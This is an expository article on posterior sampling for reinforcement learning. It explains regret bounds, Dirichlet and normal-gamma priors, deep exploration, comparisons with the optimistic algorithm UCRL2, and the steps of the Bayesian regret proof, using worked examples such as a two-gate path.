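# Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning and regret bounds that scale with dimension

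## Markov decision processes, regret and priors

Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL) is an algorithm for acting well in an environment whose rules are initially unknown. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the environments it might be facing. Before each round, it samples one from this distribution and follows the plan that would be best in that environment for the whole round. PSRL builds on a method that William Thompson proposed in 1933 for allocating patients between two treatments in a clinical trial. It extends the method to problems in which each action also changes the situation the agent faces next.

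Theorists judge a reinforcement learning algorithm by its regret, which is the reward it gives up while learning. When the environment has few states, they can bound regret in terms of the number of states. Many practical environments have far too many states for such a bound to be useful, so theorists ask whether regret can depend on something smaller, such as the number of parameters that describe the environment.

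### States, policies and backward planning

Reinforcement learning studies agents that learn from the rewards of their actions. It usually models the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP) with S states and A actions. At each step the agent observes the current state, picks an action, receives a random reward (here always between 0 and 1) and moves to a random next state. The distributions of the reward and next state depend only on the current state and action. In a finite-horizon MDP, the agent interacts with the environment in episodes of H steps, each starting from a newly drawn initial state, so K episodes take T = HK steps. In a *tabular* MDP, the agent infers nothing about one state-action pair from what it learns about another.

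A policy π is a rule that names an action for every state and every step of the episode. Its value function Vₕ^π(s) is the expected total reward from step h to the end of the episode, starting in state s. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, compute it with the Bellman recursion, which works backwards from the last step:

Vₕ^π(s) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₕ₊₁^π(s′), with a = π(s, h)

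Here r(s, a) is the mean reward, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to s′, the sum runs over all next states s′, and the value after the last step is zero. The best policy takes the action with the largest right-hand side at each state and step. Its value is written Vₕ(s), without the superscript.

Take a machine that is either good or worn, and an operator who can run it or repair it. Running a good machine earns 1 and leaves it good or worn with equal probability. Running a worn machine earns 0.4 and leaves it worn. A repair earns nothing and leaves the machine good. With H = 3, the calculation starts at step 3, where only the immediate reward counts, and moves up:

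| Step | Value if good | Value if worn |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 (run) | 0.4 (run) |
| 2 | 1 + ½·1 + ½·0.4 = 1.7 (run) | 0 + 1 = 1 (repair) |
| 1 | 1 + ½·1.7 + ½·1 = 2.35 (run) | 0 + 1.7 = 1.7 (repair) |

At step 2 a worn machine is worth repairing, because running it would yield only 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. At step 3 it is not, because no later steps remain to benefit from the repair. The best action depends on both the step and the state, so a finite-horizon policy takes both as inputs. This computation, called *planning*, takes on the order of HS²A multiplications and requires every r and every P, which a reinforcement learning agent starts without.

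### Regret and the meaning of √T

Suppose the operator does not know what repairs do and runs the machine at every step. Starting from a worn machine, this policy earns 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 per episode, against 1.7 for the best policy. The difference of 0.5 is the regret of the episode. In general, if the agent follows policy πₖ in episode k and the episode starts in state s₁,

Δₖ = V₁(s₁) − V₁^πₖ(s₁),

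with both values computed in the true MDP, and averaged over s₁ if the starting state is random. Total regret is the sum of Δₖ over the K episodes. It compares expected totals, so a run of bad luck under the best policy costs no regret.

Regret cannot exceed HK = T, the most an agent could have earned. An operator who never tries a repair loses 0.5 in every episode that starts with a worn machine, so regret grows in proportion to T. When regret is of order √T, the average loss per step is of order 1/√T and shrinks towards zero. After 10,000 steps √T is 100 and the average is 0.01. After a million steps √T is 1,000 and the average is 0.001, so a hundred times as many steps makes the average loss ten times smaller.

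O(·) denotes an upper bound up to constant factors, and Ω(·) denotes a lower bound up to constant factors. The tilde in Õ(·) means that logarithmic factors are dropped too. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves an upper bound of order √(SAH³K · log⁵(SAHK/δ)) that holds with probability at least 1 − δ, which Õ notation shortens to Õ(√(SAH³K)). If SAHK/δ is one million, the omitted factor is about 700. Õ notation therefore describes how regret grows but is a poor guide to its size in a particular case.

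### Priors and posteriors

A prior is the agent's probability distribution over an unknown quantity before it sees data, and the posterior is that distribution updated on the data by Bayes' rule. A simple example is a coin with unknown probability θ of success and a Beta(1,1) prior, which is uniform and so gives every θ between 0 and 1 the same density. If the coin fails once, Bayes' rule multiplies the density at each θ by 1 − θ, the probability of a failure, and rescales the result to 2(1 − θ), which is the Beta(1,2) distribution. The mean of θ drops from 1/2 to 1/3, and the probability that θ exceeds 1/2 drops from 1/2 to 1/4.

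The agent updates its belief in the same way after every toss. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) explains that each success adds one to α in a Beta(α, β) belief and each failure adds one to β. The mean is α/(α + β), and a larger α + β means that the mean is based on more evidence. Beta(6,4) and Beta(600,400) both have mean 0.6, but the standard deviation is about 0.15 for Beta(6,4) and 0.015 for Beta(600,400).

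A transition in an MDP is like the roll of a die with S faces. A Dirichlet distribution can represent beliefs about the die's probabilities, as a Beta distribution can for a coin. With three possible next states, Dirichlet(1,1,1) is the uniform prior. Observing one transition to the second state updates it to Dirichlet(1,2,1), which has mean probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. A Dirichlet prior for each state-action pair and a prior for each mean reward together form a prior over MDPs. In a simulation in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, Osband and Van Roy (2017) put a uniform Dirichlet prior on the unknown transitions and a normal prior on the rewards.

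Such a prior treats the pairs as independent, but other priors make them dependent. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Goo and Hong, 2026) allows priors under which "observing one component may update beliefs about any other". For example, an engineer who knows that two machines are the same model would treat a breakdown in one as evidence about the other.

### Two ways to average regret

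Regret depends on the true MDP, which the agent does not know. *Bayesian regret* is the average regret over MDPs drawn from the agent's prior. *Worst-case regret*, also called frequentist regret, is a bound that holds for every MDP in a class. The two can differ greatly. If the prior gives 99% probability to an MDP on which the agent's regret is 10 and 1% to another on which it is 1,000, the Bayesian regret is 19.9 and the worst-case regret is 1,000.

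A worst-case bound implies the same bound on Bayesian regret for any prior over the class, because an average cannot exceed a maximum. The reverse holds only in part. Regret is never negative, so the regret of an MDP with prior probability p is at most the Bayesian regret divided by p. This guarantee is useful for two candidate MDPs, but with a million equally likely ones the bound is a million times the Bayesian regret. Under a continuous prior such as the Dirichlet, each single MDP has probability zero, so the argument gives no bound on its regret. Osband, Van Roy and Russo considered Bayesian regret a natural measure but acknowledged that bounds for the worst-case MDP were more common in the literature. A Bayesian bound also assumes that the environment is drawn from the agent's prior, which is unjustified if the prior was chosen carelessly.

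### Models, values and optimism

*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) divides the field into two broad paradigms, model-based and model-free. A model-based agent estimates the rewards and transition probabilities and then plans with them. A model-free agent estimates the value function or the policy directly, without estimating the transition probabilities. PSRL is model-based. Zhang and colleagues note that model-free algorithms generally need storage of order SAH, while a table of estimated transitions can take S²AH. With S = 1,000 states, A = 10 actions and H = 20 steps, SAH is 200,000 numbers and S²AH is 200 million.

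Either kind of agent fails if it always takes the action it currently estimates to be best. Russo and colleagues give an example with three slot machines that pay out with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and an agent that starts with a Beta(1,1) belief about each. If the agent tries the worst machine first and wins twice, its estimate for that machine rises to 3/4 while the other two stay at 1/2, so it plays the same machine again. As it keeps playing, the estimate settles near 0.7, still above 1/2, so the agent will probably never try the other machines and will keep losing an average of 0.2 per pull compared with the best one.

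The classical remedy is optimism, which means rating each option by the most favourable value that the data still allow. For slot machines, a standard version adds a bonus of √(1.5 · log t / n) to each machine's estimated value, where t is the number of pulls so far and n is the number on that machine. At t = 1,000, the bonus is about 1.0 for a machine with ten pulls and 0.1 for one with a thousand. In an MDP, an optimistic agent builds a confidence set, meaning a set of models that contains the true one with high probability, and picks the policy and model from that set with the highest value together. The agent then either earns that value or, if the model was too favourable, collects data that count against it and shrink the set. PSRL replaces the most favourable model with a random draw from the posterior.

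### What a learner without assumptions must lose

If an agent knows nothing else about its environment, no exploration strategy can remove the dependence of its worst-case regret on S and A. In *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*, Osband and Van Roy (2014) cite a result by Jaksch, Ortner and Auer that any algorithm that applies to all MDPs has regret Ω(√(SAT)) on some MDP.

The reason is easiest to see with a single state and A slot machines. Osband and Van Roy (2016) sketch the argument in *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning*. After T pulls, the agent has tried some machine no more than about T/A times. An average over n pulls is accurate only to about 1/√n, so the agent can hardly tell whether that machine pays with probability 1/2 or 1/2 + √(A/T). If it is the better machine, the agent has lost √(A/T) on most of its T pulls, or √(AT) in total. The full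 proof gives a lower bound on regret of √(AT)/24.

A good option can be harder to find in an MDP with more states. Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, construct an MDP in which the agent can wait at the start for a limited number of steps before walking down a branching tree to a leaf. From there it moves to either a good state, which gives reward until the episode ends, or a bad state, which never gives reward. The two states are equally likely except under one combination of step, leaf and action, which makes the good state slightly more likely. There are on the order of HSA combinations, so the problem resembles a bandit problem with that many arms and rewards of order H, and the regret over K episodes is of order H√(HSAK) = H√(SAT). When the transition rules are the same at every step, the lower bound falls to √(HSAT),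 which is still no smaller than √(SAT).

The proof averages over the hidden combinations. Goo and Hong observe that the random choice of combination can be treated as a prior, so the lower bound also applies to Bayesian regret under the worst prior. The problem may be much easier under other priors.

A production line of 30 machines, each in one of ten conditions, has S = 10³⁰ possible states. If the operator has ten actions, SA = 10³¹. No agent can lose more than T, so a regret bound of √(SAT) is informative only when T is larger than SA. At a billion steps per second, 10³¹ steps take about 3 × 10¹⁴ years, more than 20,000 times the age of the universe. Until then, even an algorithm that matched the lower bound would have no useful guarantee. Zhang and colleagues write the lower bound as min{√(SAH³K), HK}, which equals HK for fewer than about SAH episodes. Over that period, every learner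 loses a constant fraction of the available reward on some MDP.

Anyone who runs a factory already knows something about how its machines interact. Osband and Van Roy give the example of a production line where, within one time step, only a machine's direct neighbours can influence it. Each machine's next condition then depends on at most three current conditions, its own and those of its two neighbours. With 30 machines and 10 possible conditions for each, describing the whole line takes 30 × 10³ × 10 = 300,000 probabilities per action, compared with 10⁶⁰ for an unrestricted table.

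When states are continuous, the number of states S is infinite, so √(SAT) gives no finite bound. But if a vehicle's next position and velocity are a linear function of six state variables and two controls, plus noise, then 6 × 8 = 48 coefficients determine its average motion. In *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension*, Osband and Van Roy (2014) therefore look for regret bounds that scale with the "dimensionality, rather than cardinality" of the system.

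## How posterior sampling for reinforcement learning works

### From two treatments to whole environments

Thompson's 1933 rule is a way to choose between two treatments of unknown effectiveness. The doctor gives each patient a treatment with probability equal to the chance that it is the better one, given the results so far. If treatment A is 80% likely to cure more patients than treatment B, the next patient gets A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. As results accumulate, these probabilities move towards 1 and 0, and the doctor stops experimenting with the worse treatment.

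The doctor can draw one plausible cure rate for each treatment from its posterior and prescribe the treatment with the higher draw, without calculating the probabilities. Russo and colleagues describe an agent that has tried two options a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third option five times, with 2 successes. Thompson sampling picks the three with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. There is still a fair chance that the third option succeeds more than 60% of the time, because it has been tried only five times, but the second option's thousand trials practically rule this out for it. An agent that explored by picking options at random would try the second as often as the third.

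Strens (2000) extended the idea to MDPs in *A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning*. The method sampled a complete MDP at the start of each trial, computed its best policy by dynamic programming and followed that policy until the trial ended. One test problem was a chain of five states with a reward of 10 at the far end, a reward of 2 for going back to the start, and a 20% chance that an action would have the opposite effect. The best policy earns an average of 3,677 per 1,000 steps. Strens's method earned 3,158 in the first 1,000 steps and 3,611 in the second. Q-learning, a model-free method that keeps running estimates of each action's value, earned about 1,600 in each period when combined with occasional random actions.

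In a maze with 264 states, Strens's method earned a reward of 750 in the first 20,000 steps, against 1,508 for an agent that also learned a model but explored by a hand-written rule. By the eighth block of 20,000 steps, Strens's method was slightly ahead, with 1,864 against 1,856. Strens stated that the method always converges to the optimal policy in a fixed environment with discrete states, but gave no bound on the reward lost while learning.

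Strens called the method "Bayesian DP", where DP stands for dynamic programming. In 2013 Osband and colleagues renamed it PSRL because the old name suggested the Bayes-optimal solution, which PSRL neither computes nor directly approximates. They also proved a regret bound for it, one of the first for an algorithm that does not rely on optimism.

### Policies as arms

In a bandit problem, the agent chooses among slot machines, or "arms". Russo and colleagues show that a finite-horizon MDP becomes a bandit problem if each round is an episode and each arm is a policy. The payout is then the episode's total reward, and PSRL is ordinary Thompson sampling over these arms.

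There are A^(SH) deterministic policies, because each one assigns an action to every state and step. With six states, two actions and 20 steps, there are 2¹²⁰, or about 10³⁶. The agent finds the best policy for the sampled MDP by planning, without listing them all. It also doesn't have to try each policy, because a transition observed under one is evidence about every other policy that might take the same action in the same state.

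The agent chooses each policy with the posterior probability that it is optimal, a property known as *probability matching*. If M* is the true MDP and Mₖ the one sampled before episode k, then, as *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (2023) puts it in symbols,

P(Mₖ = M | history) = P(M* = M | history) for every MDP M.

Planning turns each MDP into a policy by a fixed rule. The policy πₖ that the agent follows therefore has the same distribution as the unknown optimal policy π*:

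P(πₖ = π | history) = P(π* = π | history) for every policy π.

The regret proof starts from the same equality. Both probabilities come from the agent's posterior, so an agent with a badly wrong prior matches the wrong probabilities.

### One episode, step by step

Before the first episode, the agent needs a prior over MDPs and the episode length H. It then repeats the following steps.

1. It forms the posterior by updating the prior on all transitions and rewards from earlier episodes. In episode 1 the posterior is the prior.
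2. It draws one MDP from the posterior, with a specific transition probability and mean reward in every position.
3. It computes the best policy for that MDP by working backwards from step H, as if the MDP were the true environment.
4. It follows this policy for H steps in the real environment, even if what it observes contradicts the sampled MDP.
5. It adds the observed transitions and rewards to the history and returns to step 1.

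In step 2, the agent draws probabilities rather than outcomes. For a machine that may break down, it might draw a breakdown probability of 0.3. The planner then averages over both outcomes, with weights of 0.3 for a breakdown and 0.7 for no breakdown.

In their simulations, Osband and colleagues used Dirichlet priors on the transitions with every parameter set to 1/S, so each prior counts as much as a single observation. With six states, one observed transition raises the mean probability of that next state from 1/6 to (1/6 + 1)/2 = 7/12. Under a uniform prior, where every parameter is 1, it would rise only to 2/7. Small parameters suit environments where each action leads to only a few states, because most draws then put most of the probability on a few next states. Strens made a stricter assumption, allowing only the next states already observed plus one other.

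For rewards, the usual choice is a normal-gamma prior, which describes a normal distribution whose mean and variance are both unknown. It places a gamma distribution on the precision (one divided by the variance) and, for each precision, a normal distribution on the mean. To sample a mean reward, the agent draws a precision first and then a mean. If the prior mean μ₀ counts as n₀ observations, and n observed rewards average x̄, the posterior mean is

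(n₀μ₀ + n·x̄) / (n₀ + n).

Osband and colleagues used μ₀ = 1 and n₀ = 1. With these values, four rewards averaging 0.2 give a posterior mean of (1 + 0.8)/5 = 0.36. A prior mean of 1 is high when rewards lie between 0 and 1. It makes untried actions look attractive in many early draws, so some of the agent's early exploration comes from the prior.

These priors are *conjugate*, so the posterior belongs to the same family as the prior and is easy to sample. For other priors, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Initial Pure Exploration* (2017) points to Markov chain Monte Carlo, which produces approximate samples through a long sequence of small random changes. Planning still requires solving one known MDP per episode, but Goo and Hong note that exact inference may be difficult.

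### A path with two gates

Suppose that in each episode an agent chooses between a safe option with a reward of 0.3 and a risky path with two gates. Gate 1 opens with probability p₁. If it opens, the agent reaches gate 2, which opens with probability p₂. The risky path gives a reward of 1 if both gates open and 0 otherwise. Both probabilities are unknown and have independent uniform priors.

The path is worth p₁p₂, which has a prior mean of ½ × ½ = 0.25. A greedy agent compares 0.25 with 0.3 and takes the safe option. It learns nothing about the gates by doing so, so it makes the same choice in every later episode. But the path is the better choice whenever p₁p₂ exceeds 0.3, and under the uniform priors the probability of this is

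P(p₁p₂ > 0.3) = 1 − 0.3 + 0.3 · ln 0.3 ≈ 0.34.

In those environments the greedy agent loses an average of about 0.21 per episode. Its Bayesian regret is therefore about 0.34 × 0.21 ≈ 0.07 per episode. The total reaches about 72 after 1,000 episodes and keeps growing in proportion to K.

A PSRL agent draws a value for each gate. If it draws p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.6, the path is worth 0.48 in the sampled MDP, so the agent takes it. If it draws 0.5 and 0.4, the path is worth 0.2 and the agent takes the safe option. Overall it tries the path with probability 0.34, so its first attempt comes, on average, in about the third episode. That attempt costs 0.05 in expected immediate reward and changes the posterior as follows:

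| Result of the first attempt | Probability of this result | Mean of p₁p₂ afterwards | Probability of trying the path next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate 1 stays shut | 1/2 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Gate 1 opens, gate 2 stays shut | 1/4 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Both gates open | 1/4 | 0.44 | 0.69 |

The first two results both give no reward, but they change the agent's beliefs differently. An agent that fails at gate 2 has already passed gate 1, so its posterior becomes Beta(2,1) for gate 1 and Beta(1,2) for gate 2. Its probability of taking the path falls only from 0.34 to 0.29. A failure at gate 1 comes with no such success, and the probability falls to 0.19. An agent that recorded only the path's total reward could not distinguish the two failures.

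The agent may soon try again after a failure. If a greedy agent made one attempt and failed, it would never make another, because both posterior means are below 0.3.

### Why the draw lasts a whole episode

The agent in the gate example makes only one choice per episode. When success takes a long series of correct choices, how long the agent keeps its sampled MDP matters. In *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, Osband, Van Roy and Wen (2014) illustrate this with a chain of S states. The agent starts at the left end and has S − 1 steps, just enough to reach the right end. Moving left always works, but moving right works with probability 1 − 1/S and otherwise takes the agent left. Only the rightmost state gives a reward, which is 1. The best policy, moving right at every step, succeeds with probability (1 − 1/S)^(S−1), or about 0.38 for 20 states.

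Many reinforcement learning algorithms explore by randomising individual actions. Under ε-greedy exploration, the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value but takes a random one with a small probability ε. Under Boltzmann exploration, it takes each action with a probability that increases with its estimated value. Until the agent first reaches the reward, all value estimates in the chain are zero, so both methods choose left or right with equal probability at every step. The chance of choosing "right" S − 1 times in a row is 1 in 2^(S−1), or 1 in 524,288 with 20 states. Such a run reaches the reward only 38% of the time, so the agent needs about 1.4 million episodes on average to reach it once. Each additional state roughly doubles the number of episodes needed.

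A PSRL agent randomises only when it draws the MDP. If the right end of the sampled chain has a high reward and the moves towards it are reliable, the agent plans to go right at every step. It may not reach the end, but its next draw takes into account the new data about the states along the way.

Sampling from the posterior would not help much if the agent drew a new MDP at every step. Russo and colleagues show this with a chain that has a reward at one end. The agent starts in the middle, N steps from each end, and knows everything except which end has the reward, with both equally likely. If it keeps one draw for the whole episode, it walks straight to one end and learns where the reward is. If it redraws after each step, each new draw is equally likely to favour either end, and the chance of reaching an end within N steps shrinks exponentially with N. Russo and colleagues call exploration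 that follows a plan over many steps *deep exploration*. Strens made the same argument in 2000, writing that an agent can test a hypothesis by "taking a coherent course of action". Keeping the draw also saves computation, since the agent plans once per episode instead of once per step.

The drawback is that the agent cannot react to what it learns until the episode ends. If the second of 20 steps shows that the sampled MDP is wrong, the agent still follows the plan for the remaining 18.

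Some environments never reset, so the agent has to set its own episode length. According to Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes*, the agent may never learn a policy whose rewards take longer to arrive if episodes are too short, and it keeps following outdated plans if they are too long. Sometimes the problem has a natural length, such as one day for a power plant. If the agent discounts a reward t steps away by a factor of γᵗ, a length of around 1/(1 − γ) is reasonable, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99. Another option is to start a new episode whenever the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled. The length of an episode then depends on the data collected during it, and the standard regret proof for PSRL no longer applies.

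### Bayes-optimal planning

A Bayes-optimal agent maximises its expected total reward over its remaining episodes. It chooses each action based on both the immediate reward and how the resulting information could improve its later choices. In the gate example, its behaviour therefore depends on how many episodes remain.

With two episodes left, taking the safe option twice earns 0.6. Trying the path first earns 0.25 on average in the first episode. With probability 1/4 both gates open, and the agent takes the path again for an expected 4/9. Otherwise it returns to the safe option. The total is 0.25 + ¼ × 4/9 + ¾ × 0.3 ≈ 0.586, so the agent should play safe. With three episodes left, the agent can repeat a successful path in two later episodes, and the total becomes 0.25 + ¼ × 8/9 + ¾ × 0.6 ≈ 0.922, compared with 0.9 for playing safe. The Bayes-optimal agent now always tries the path. A PSRL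 agent with the same beliefs tries it with probability 0.34 in both cases, and would do the same in the last episode, when it can no longer use what it learns.

*A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) explains why researchers rarely compute the Bayes-optimal policy. The planner has to treat the agent's belief as part of the state, and each possible observation leads to a new belief. In an example with two states and two actions, the planner has to consider 4^d combinations of state and belief at depth d, which is about a trillion at a depth of 20 steps. According to the survey, the first tractable method for this problem at a horizon of 25 steps was an approximation that Duff published in 2003. PSRL avoids this growth because its planner ignores future learning and works with the original S states.

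### Optimistic planning and UCRL2

UCRL2 (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) is an optimistic algorithm whose confidence set of MDPs is centred on the observed averages. It must optimise over all the MDPs in that set at once, whereas PSRL solves only the one it has sampled.

Osband and colleagues argued in 2013 that UCRL2 also explores too much. It sets separate bounds for each state-action pair, so its confidence set includes MDPs in which every estimate is wrong in the agent's favour at once. In the gate example, if an optimistic agent rates each gate at the 90th percentile of its uniform prior, it values the path at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The probability that the path is worth more than that is only about 2%. A PSRL agent draws the two gates independently, so it rarely draws two very high values together. The difference between the two agents is larger on longer paths.

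An algorithm called BOSS combines posterior sampling with optimism by drawing many MDPs from the posterior and merging them into one optimistic environment. *Towards instance-dependent regret optimality in Episodic MDPs with Posterior Sampling* (2026) instead modifies PSRL to separate exploration from exploitation. The agent checks whether the best policy for the sampled MDP is also optimal in the MDP estimated from the data. If it is, the agent follows the best policy for the estimated MDP. If not, it follows a fixed exploration policy for that episode.

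### The 2013 simulations

Osband and colleagues compared PSRL with UCRL2 in two kinds of environment. RiverSwim is a standard test with six states in a row. The agent starts at the left end, where it can collect a small reward. Swimming left, with the current, always succeeds, while swimming right often fails, but the right end offers a much larger reward. The other environments were randomly generated MDPs with ten states and five actions. Each environment came in a version that reset every 20 steps and a version that never reset, in which PSRL borrowed UCRL2's rule of starting a new episode when the visits to some state-action pair had doubled. The regret totals cover 10,000 steps, with 20 simulations per environment:

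| Environment | PSRL | UCRL2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim, 20-step episodes | 68.8 | 1,260 | 18 |
| RiverSwim, no resets | 106 | 3,640 | 34 |
| Random MDPs, 20-step episodes | 10,400 | 59,200 | 5.7 |
| Random MDPs, no resets | 7,300 | 113,000 | 15 |

Over the 500 episodes of RiverSwim, PSRL lost an average of 0.14 per episode, compared with 2.5 for UCRL2. PSRL also did much better in 50 longer runs of 100,000 steps without resets.

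The random MDPs favoured PSRL, because Osband and colleagues generated them from the same prior that they gave the agent. RiverSwim is a fairer test, since it is a fixed environment that the prior was not designed to match. Some of the totals for the random MDPs are also larger than 10,000, which would be impossible over 10,000 steps if mean rewards lay between 0 and 1. The normal-gamma prior allows means outside that range, so these environments fall outside the assumptions of the paper's regret bound.

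UCRL2's large losses may partly reflect its cautious confidence bounds, which its designers chose to make a proof work. In a bandit simulation by Russo and colleagues, an agent recommended lists of 100 items chosen from 1,000. Over 20,000 rounds, a standard optimistic algorithm had a regret of 1,223, compared with 72 for Thompson sampling. Shrinking the optimistic bonus to a twentieth of its size reduced the algorithm's regret to 115. With lists of 10 items chosen from 50, the optimistic algorithm with a tuned bonus had a regret of 160, compared with 183 for Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling needed no tuning in either case, but it started from the distribution that had generated the items.

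## Why a sampled MDP can stand in for the true one

The simulations covered only two kinds of environment, but in the same 2013 paper, Osband and colleagues proved that PSRL has a Bayesian regret of Õ(HS√(AT)) under any prior over tabular MDPs. Such a proof must account for the value of the best policy in the true MDP, which the agent never observes. Optimistic algorithms replace this value with an estimate that is almost certainly at least as high. The proof for PSRL instead uses the value of the best policy in the sampled MDP, which the agent can compute when it plans.

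### The posterior sampling identity

Let g be a rule that assigns a number to every MDP, and suppose that the history before episode k settles what the rule is. Then the true MDP M* and the sampled MDP Mₖ satisfy

E[g(M*) | history] = E[g(Mₖ) | history].

This *posterior sampling identity* restates probability matching in terms of averages. It holds because PSRL draws Mₖ from the posterior, which is the distribution of M* given the history. It holds for any prior and from the first episode, when the agent has no data. As Goo and Hong point out, it does not make the sampled MDP equal to the true one. An agent that has learned little will usually draw an MDP quite unlike the true one.

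If V(M) is the value of the best policy in M, then the identity with g = V implies that V(M*) and V(Mₖ) have the same average. In the gate example, the value of the best policy is the larger of the safe reward, 0.3, and the value of the path, p₁p₂. Under the uniform priors, this averages about 0.372 for both the true MDP and the sampled one.

The condition on g matters because the agent's policy πₖ depends on Mₖ, so the history alone does not determine the function that maps an MDP M to V(M, πₖ). In the sampled MDP, πₖ is the best policy, and its value V(Mₖ, πₖ) averages 0.372. In the true MDP, the agent takes the path with probability 0.339, earning 0.25 on average when it does, and otherwise collects 0.3, so V(M*, πₖ) averages only 0.3 − 0.339 × 0.05 ≈ 0.283.

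### Replacing the unknown optimum

The regret of episode k is Δₖ = V(M*) − V(M*, πₖ). Since V(Mₖ) equals V(Mₖ, πₖ), adding and subtracting it gives

Δₖ = [V(M*) − V(Mₖ)] + [V(Mₖ, πₖ) − V(M*, πₖ)].

The first bracket averages to zero by the identity, so expected regret equals the average of the second bracket, which does not involve the unknown optimal policy. The second bracket is the value of πₖ in the sampled MDP minus its value in the true one.

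In the first episode of the gate example, the expected regret is 0.372 − 0.283 = 0.089. Calculating the gap directly gives the same number. When the agent plays safe, it expects 0.3 and earns 0.3, so the gap is zero. When it takes the path, it expects 0.512 on average in the sampled MDPs that led to this choice but earns only 0.25 on average in the true one. Multiplying the difference of 0.262 by the 0.339 probability of taking the path gives 0.089.

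Regret and gap can differ in a single episode. Suppose the path is worth 0.48 in the true MDP and 0.2 in the sampled one. The agent plays safe, so its regret is 0.18 and the gap is zero. If the two MDPs are swapped, the agent takes the path, its regret is 0.1 and the gap is 0.28. Over the two cases, regret and gap both total 0.28. Given the history, M* and Mₖ are independent draws from the posterior, so the two cases are equally likely. The totals also match when any other pair of MDPs is swapped. Over K episodes, the differences between regret and gap typically total at most about H√K, which is small compared with the final bound.

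Proofs for optimistic algorithms split regret in the same way, with the most favourable MDP in place of Mₖ. Their first bracket is almost never positive, because the algorithm picks an MDP that is at least as good as the true one. In 2017 Osband and Van Roy used this similarity to turn regret bounds for optimistic algorithms into bounds for PSRL. If an optimistic algorithm with a proof of this form has regret at most f in every MDP, with probability at least 1 − 1/T, then the Bayesian regret of PSRL is at most 2f + 2. The bound holds even if no computer could run the optimistic algorithm in a reasonable time.

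### Breaking the gap into one-step errors

The gap compares totals over a whole episode, while the agent's data concern single steps. The next part of the proof connects the two. Let Wₕ(s) be the expected reward from step h onwards under πₖ in the sampled MDP, and Uₕ(s) the same quantity in the true MDP. Subtracting the Bellman recursion for U from the one for W gives

W₁(s₁) − U₁(s₁) = e₁ + Σ P*(s′ | s₁, a₁) · [W₂(s′) − U₂(s′)].

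The first term is the one-step *Bellman error*,

e₁ = rₖ(s₁, a₁) − r*(s₁, a₁) + Σ [Pₖ(s′ | s₁, a₁) − P*(s′ | s₁, a₁)] · W₂(s′),

where rₖ and Pₖ belong to the sampled MDP and r* and P* to the true one. It measures how far the sampled MDP misjudges the immediate reward and the next state, with each next state weighted by its value in the sampled MDP. The remaining sum is the average gap at step 2, in the state the agent actually reaches. The same subtraction applies there, and repeating it up to step H gives

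V(Mₖ, πₖ) − V(M*, πₖ) = E[e₁ + e₂ + … + e_H | M*, Mₖ].

The expectation is over the states that the agent visits in the real environment.

The case with a gap of 0.28 shows how this works. The gates open with probabilities 0.8 and 0.6 in the sampled MDP, and 0.5 and 0.4 in the true one. At gate 1, the error is (0.8 − 0.5) × 0.6 = 0.18, because reaching gate 2 is worth 0.6 in the sampled MDP. At gate 2, the error is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, but the agent gets there only half the time in the true MDP, so it contributes 0.1. The two add up to 0.28.

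Only the state-action pairs the agent visits contribute errors. Each visit adds an observation of that pair, so no pair can cause large errors for long.

### Confidence sets that only the proof uses

The proof bounds the errors by showing that both MDPs are close to the data. It measures the distance between two transition distributions by the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all next states. If 100 next states are equally likely and the agent has seen 400 transitions, each observed frequency is off by about 0.004 on average, and the errors add up to 0.4. In general, the expected distance after n transitions to S possible states is at most about √(S/n), which is 0.5 here.

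For each episode, Osband and colleagues define a confidence set of all MDPs whose mean rewards and transition distributions are within

βₖ(s, a) = √(14 · S · log(2SAK·tₖ) / max{1, n})

of the observed averages at every state-action pair. Here n is the number of earlier visits to the pair and tₖ is the step at which the episode begins. A result from the analysis of UCRL2 shows that the true MDP lies outside this set with probability at most 1/K.

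The proof applies the identity a second time, to the rule that assigns 1 to an MDP outside the confidence set and 0 to one inside it. This rule is permitted because the history determines the set. The true MDP lies outside the set with probability at most 1/K, so the sampled MDP does too. An episode in which either MDP is outside adds at most H to the regret. This happens with probability at most 2/K per episode, so over K episodes it adds at most K × 2/K × H = 2H to the expected regret.

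When the true and sampled MDPs are both within βₖ of the same observed averages, they are within 2βₖ of each other. No value in the sampled MDP exceeds H, so the Bellman error at a visited state-action pair is at most of order H·βₖ. PSRL never computes the confidence sets that βₖ defines, so a larger βₖ weakens the guarantee without changing the agent's behaviour. In UCRL2, a larger βₖ would lead to more exploration.

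### Counting visits

It remains to add up the widths βₖ along the agent's path. Apart from S and the logarithm, the width at a pair with n earlier visits is 1/√n. If the agent visits a pair N times in total, these terms add up to

1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√N ≤ 2√N.

The visit counts N add up to T, and the sum of 2√N over the SA state-action pairs is largest when the agent visits each pair equally often, T/(SA) times. The sum is then SA × 2√(T/(SA)) = 2√(SAT). With 12 pairs and 10,000 steps, this is about 693. If the agent spent all its steps on one pair, the sum would be 200.

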